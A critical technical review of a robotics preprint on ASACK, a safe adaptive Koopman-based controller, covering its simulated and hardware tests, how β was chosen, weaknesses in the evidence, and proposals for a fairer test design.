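In the example, a suitable set exists if the engineers know θ to within ±r and r is below 1. The smallest one is |x| ≤ 0.1/(1 − r), which is 0.125 for r = 0.2 and 1 for r = 0.9. If r = 1, no bounded set is suitable, because the next state can be up to |x| + 0.1 away from the prediction in either direction, so the worst case is always farther from zero than x.

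The robot can still learn safely with r = 1. From x = 1, it lands between −1.1 and 1.1, and this one step determines θ to within ±0.1. The next step brings it to within 0.21 of zero, and it stays close to zero afterwards, so it would never hit a wall at 1.2. SEELS could not start here because its safe set has to work with one fixed controller for every possible θ. This robot is safe only because its controller learns from the first step.

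## Tests of a complete controller on simulated and real robots

Sah and colleagues tested ASACK on three simulated robots and one real one. In each test, they trained the model offline under normal conditions, and the controller then had to adapt to a robot that behaved differently. ASACK respected its safety limits in every reported test and tracked paths much better than the other methods. It's harder to tell how much learning, exploration and the barrier each contributed, because most of the comparisons vary more than one of them.

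The tests used three baselines. The first, called the fixed model here, plans with ASACK's offline Koopman model and never updates it. The second is the group's earlier method, which trains a neural network online to correct the model. The third is Abraham and Murphey's active learning method, which explores but has no state constraints.

| Robot and task | Change from training | β | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
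| 3R arm, corridor with obstacles | Links 40% lighter | 1,000 | None |
| 3R arm, corridor only | Links 60% lighter | 10,000 | All three |
| 3R arm, free tracking | Link mass −90% to +90% | 1,000, then reduced | All three |
| Two quadrotors among obstacles | Mass +20%, wind 3 m/s | 10 | None |
| One quadrotor among obstacles | Mass +60%, wind 5 m/s | 100 | All three |
| Quadrotor, path tracking | Wind up to 6 m/s | 100, then reduced | Fixed, neural |
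| Franka arm, corridor | None, or 40% resistive torque | Not given | Fixed, neural |
| TurtleBot3 among obstacles | Real robot, with or without a ring on one wheel | Not given | Fixed, neural |

Two measures describe the learning. The prediction error is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and actual states over 15 steps. The settling time is how long this error takes to come within 10% of its final value and stay there. A method can settle quickly and still have a large error, because its settling time depends only on its own final error.

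### The arm in a corridor

The simulated 3R arm has three links, each 1 m long. Each link weighed 0.6 kg in training. In the first test, the links were 40% lighter, and the end of the arm had to pass through a narrow corridor with three obstacles. It passed through without a collision and left the reference path in places to collect data. The prediction error settled in 0.1 s, and the tightening δ fell rapidly as the model improved.

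When comparing ASACK with three baselines, Sah and colleagues removed the obstacles, made the links 60% lighter and raised β to 10,000. ASACK had no collisions with the corridor's edges, while the baselines had 266, 2,683 and 2,942. The paper doesn't define a collision, but counts this high in a run of about 30 seconds are presumably time steps spent outside the corridor. At 100 steps per second, the arm would have been outside for about 89% and 98% of the run with the two worst baselines.

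Sah and colleagues report that ASACK's prediction error settled in 0.12 s and the neural method's in 1.17 s. The neural method's error rose again after 18.49 s, which they attribute to a lack of informative data, so by their own definition it had probably not settled at 1.17 s. ASACK's figure also calls for caution, because at 100 steps per second, 0.12 s provides about 12 samples, too few to cover the 20 directions in the arm's model.

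The collision counts don't isolate the effect of learning, because only ASACK's planner took the corridor's edges into account. Sah and colleagues point out that the reference path was free of collisions, so a controller that adapted quickly enough would have stayed inside the corridor without any safety mechanism. The count is therefore a reasonable measure of how well the baselines tracked the path. But both good tracking and the barrier could have kept ASACK inside, and the test doesn't show how much each contributed. Giving the neural method the same barrier would show how many of its collisions came from poor learning, and running ASACK without its barrier would show whether it needed one here.

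### Tracking without obstacles

The free-tracking test is better evidence about learning because it had no walls or obstacles for a barrier to act on. With links 60% lighter, ASACK followed three differently shaped paths with steady errors of 0.015, 0.016 and 0.032 m. Across mass changes from −90% to +90%, its root-mean-square error stayed on the order of 0.01 m. The fixed model's error exceeded 3 m under moderate to large changes. The neural method did well at some masses but had large errors at others.

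Abraham and Murphey's method performed poorly throughout. Sah and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it recomputes the whole Koopman matrix from recent data, whereas ASACK corrects an existing one. The original method has no offline model, and the paper doesn't say whether Sah and colleagues gave it one for these tests. If they didn't, the comparison partly measures the value of offline training.

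Sah and colleagues then repeated the tracking test with β = 0, which removes the reward for information but keeps the update law. The tracking error rose quickly as the mass change grew, while the complete controller's error stayed low. This is the most convincing experiment in the paper because it changes only one component. It supports the argument that an arm that only tracks its path may not produce the data its update law needs.

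The experiment had no obstacles, so it does not show whether exploration helps as much when obstacles restrict it. It also does not show whether the planner needs the log-determinant in particular. Adding a small random signal to the motor commands might have worked too, and comparing the two would show what the log-determinant's extra computation adds.

That calculation makes ASACK take ten times as long to compute as the fixed model. With β = 0, each control step took about as long as with the fixed model, so the update law adds very little computing time. The complete controller took about as long as the neural method and Abraham and Murphey's method. Sah and colleagues measured these times over 20 trials on a laptop and plotted them on a scale marked at 1 and 10 ms. They consider all the methods fast enough for real-time use, but the fixed model's median time is missing from the sentence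 that should give it. The slowest steps also matter, because a late command can be a safety problem, and at 100 steps per second the planner has to finish every step within 10 ms.

### Quadrotors in wind

The planar quadrotor tests combined extra mass with wind. In the first, two vehicles, each 20% heavier than in training, crossed the same field of obstacles in a 3 m/s wind. They avoided the obstacles and each other, and the prediction error settled in 0.05 s.

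Sah and colleagues attribute the faster settling to the quadrotor's coupled motion, which they say naturally produces more varied data than the arm's. This is plausible, but they don't report the eigenvalues of the Gramian, which would test it directly. The mass change was also only half as large as in the arm's first test.

The comparison used a single quadrotor that was 60% heavier and flew in a 5 m/s wind. ASACK again had no collisions, while there were apparently 51 with the fixed model, 66 with the neural method and 46 with Abraham and Murphey's method. As in the arm's corridor, these baselines had no barrier, and here they had to pass obstacles.

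In the path-tracking test, ASACK's steady errors in a 4 m/s wind were between 0.009 and 0.036 m. Its root-mean-square error was lower than those of the fixed and neural models at every tested wind speed from 0 to 6 m/s.

Most of the disturbance in the heavier test came from the added mass. Adding 60% to a 2 kg vehicle increases its weight by 11.8 N. The simulation calculates the wind force as 0.1 times the square of the wind speed, which gives 2.5 N at 5 m/s and 3.6 N at 6 m/s. Sah and colleagues present the quadrotor as a test of learning a system that keeps changing, and say that the wind varied continuously. But they report only one wind speed for each condition, not how the wind varied, so a reader can't tell how fast the true model changed or compare the result with their bound on the parameter error.

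### The Franka arm and the TurtleBot3

Sah and colleagues simulated the Franka Research 3, a seven-joint arm, in Gazebo, a detailed robot simulator. The controller had to keep the whole area occupied by the end of the arm, not just a single point, inside a corridor. They ran the test once under normal conditions and once with a resistive torque at each joint equal to 40% of the torque applied there.

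ASACK stayed in the corridor with and without the disturbance. The neural method stayed inside only when there was no disturbance, and the fixed model left the corridor in both cases. The fixed model used the same kind of offline model as ASACK but did not update it, so ASACK's online learning seems to have mattered even when nothing had changed since training. The fixed model's failure contradicts Sah and colleagues' claim that ASACK's success without the disturbance confirms the quality of the offline model.

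The torque disturbance suits ASACK's model well. If each joint loses 40% of its torque, a command u has the effect of 0.6u, so replacing the input matrix B with 0.6B accounts for the change exactly, and the old lifted functions remain as good as before. An unknown load would change the arm's inertia and the pull of gravity on it, which may require functions that the old lifting doesn't contain. The Franka test shows that the controller can run with 73 lifted states and seven inputs, but it is an easier test of adaptation than a heavy load would be.

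The only hardware experiment used a TurtleBot3 Burger, a small wheeled robot whose model has just three state variables. The offline model was trained entirely on simulated data, so even the unmodified robot behaved differently from the training data. Sah and colleagues then fitted a ring around one wheel, which changed its effective radius. In a third configuration, the ring was off-centre, so the wheel's effect on the robot's motion changed as it turned, causing periodic slipping.

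With ASACK, the robot avoided the obstacles in all three configurations. With the fixed and neural models, it hit obstacles even when unmodified, and did worse with the rings. The off-centre ring is a useful test because the disturbance keeps changing and comes from a real machine. But the paper gives only plots of the robot's paths, with no tracking errors, settling times or numbers of runs. A slow robot that can stop on the spot is also much easier to keep safe than a moving arm with a heavy load. Among the hardware tests of methods with learned contraction metrics, the one on the hydraulic cylinder was more demanding, though its controller had no obstacles to avoid.

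### Choosing β by hand

Sah and colleagues chose β separately for each task. They raised it from 1,000 to 10,000 for the arm's second corridor test because the larger mass change required stronger excitation and there were no longer any obstacles. They used 10 for the two quadrotors because the vehicles were agile and had little room, and raised it to 100 for a single quadrotor because there was no risk of hitting another.

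These reasons are sensible, but they rely on information that may not be available in practice. The experimenters knew the links were 60% lighter because they had made the change themselves, but an engineer whose robot picks up an unknown load doesn't know how large the change is.

The values of β are also hard to transfer to another robot, because the effect of β depends on its size relative to the weights Q and R on tracking error and effort. If an engineer doubles both weights, β has to double as well to produce the same plan. The paper doesn't report Q or R, so a β of 10,000 on the arm doesn't necessarily mean more exploration than a β of 10 on the quadrotor.

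In the tracking tasks, Sah and colleagues reduced β as the model converged, so that the robot explored early and tracked more precisely later. They don't give a formula for the reduction or say how the controller detected convergence. If the load changed again after β had become small, the controller would do little to collect new data. Making β depend on the measured prediction error could solve this, but someone would still have to choose the scale.

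The paper also doesn't measure how exploration affects the safety margin. It plots the arm's distance from the obstacles for only one value of β. Repeating the corridor run with β at 0, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 would show whether the arm passes closer to obstacles as exploration increases, and whether the faster learning makes up for any loss of distance.

### How strong the evidence is

Sah and colleagues conclude that each of ASACK's three components is necessary for reliable performance under large changes, but their ablation removes only active learning. The fixed model lacks adaptation, exploration and the barrier, so its failure doesn't show which of the three are necessary. No test removes only the barrier. The free-tracking results, with steady errors of just a few centimetres, suggest that ASACK might often stay inside a corridor without a barrier.

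The number of runs is another weakness. The paper states a number of trials only for the computing times. For the safety results, it gives no success rates, error bars or other measure of variation between runs. There were nine tests with obstacles or a corridor: two with the 3R arm, two with quadrotors, two with the Franka arm and three with the TurtleBot3. If each was a single run, then even under the generous assumption that they were random trials of the same task, zero failures is consistent at 95% confidence with a true failure rate of up to 28%. The large differences in tracking error probably aren't due to chance, but the claim of zero violations has much less support.

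The lack of collisions is also weak evidence that the error bound was valid, since an error larger than δ does no harm far from an obstacle. To test the bound, Sah and colleagues would have to count how often the real error exceeded it. A valid 99% bound should fail about 30 times in 3,000 steps. If the calibration window holds only ten errors, the expected number is about 270, so a recording of a single run could reveal a large shortfall. The paper also doesn't report how often the planner violated its soft barrier constraints.

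The ASACK paper is a preprint dated 10 May 2026, and no peer-reviewed version or independent replication appears to have come out by early October 2026. The preprint doesn't announce a code release. Four days before its date, co-first author Rajpal Singh presented the same combination of methods as part of his doctoral research at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru. In the abstract of that talk, *Continual Koopman Learning for Data-Driven Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Singh, 2026), he claims reliable constraint satisfaction in simulations and on real robots but gives no further measurements.

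### A fairer test

Suitable baselines with safety constraints exist. *Safe Control Design for Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Koopman-based Fixed-Time Identification* (2022) combines a Koopman-based update law with a robust barrier condition, whose margin is the current error bound multiplied by the slope of the barrier function h. *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor* (2022) updates a Koopman model from operating data and uses a governor that checks each proposed input and replaces it with a safe one if necessary. Using the same safety filter with every baseline would make the collision counts easier to interpret.

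*MAKO* (2025) would be a useful comparison for the learning itself. It also updates Koopman matrices for use in MPC, and it proves that the prediction error goes to zero while the parameter errors stay bounded. The proof assumes that an exact Koopman model exists for every possible setting of the system's parameters. Sah and colleagues cite none of these three papers.

The simplest way to separate the effects of ASACK's components would be to test all eight combinations of adaptation, exploration and the barrier switched on or off. The combinations with exploration but no adaptation would mainly serve as experimental controls. All eight controllers should be tested with the same randomly chosen loads, obstacles and starting positions. If a controller completed 59 such runs without a violation, we could say with 95% confidence that its failure rate was below 5%. Showing that it was below 1%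 would take 299 runs without a violation, which is easy in simulation but slow on hardware.

Some runs should change the load halfway through. In the reported tests with altered mass, the mass was already different at the start, so ASACK never had to recover from a bound calibrated before the robot picked something up. The test should record the real error, the distance to the nearest obstacle and δ at every step, especially the first few after the pickup.
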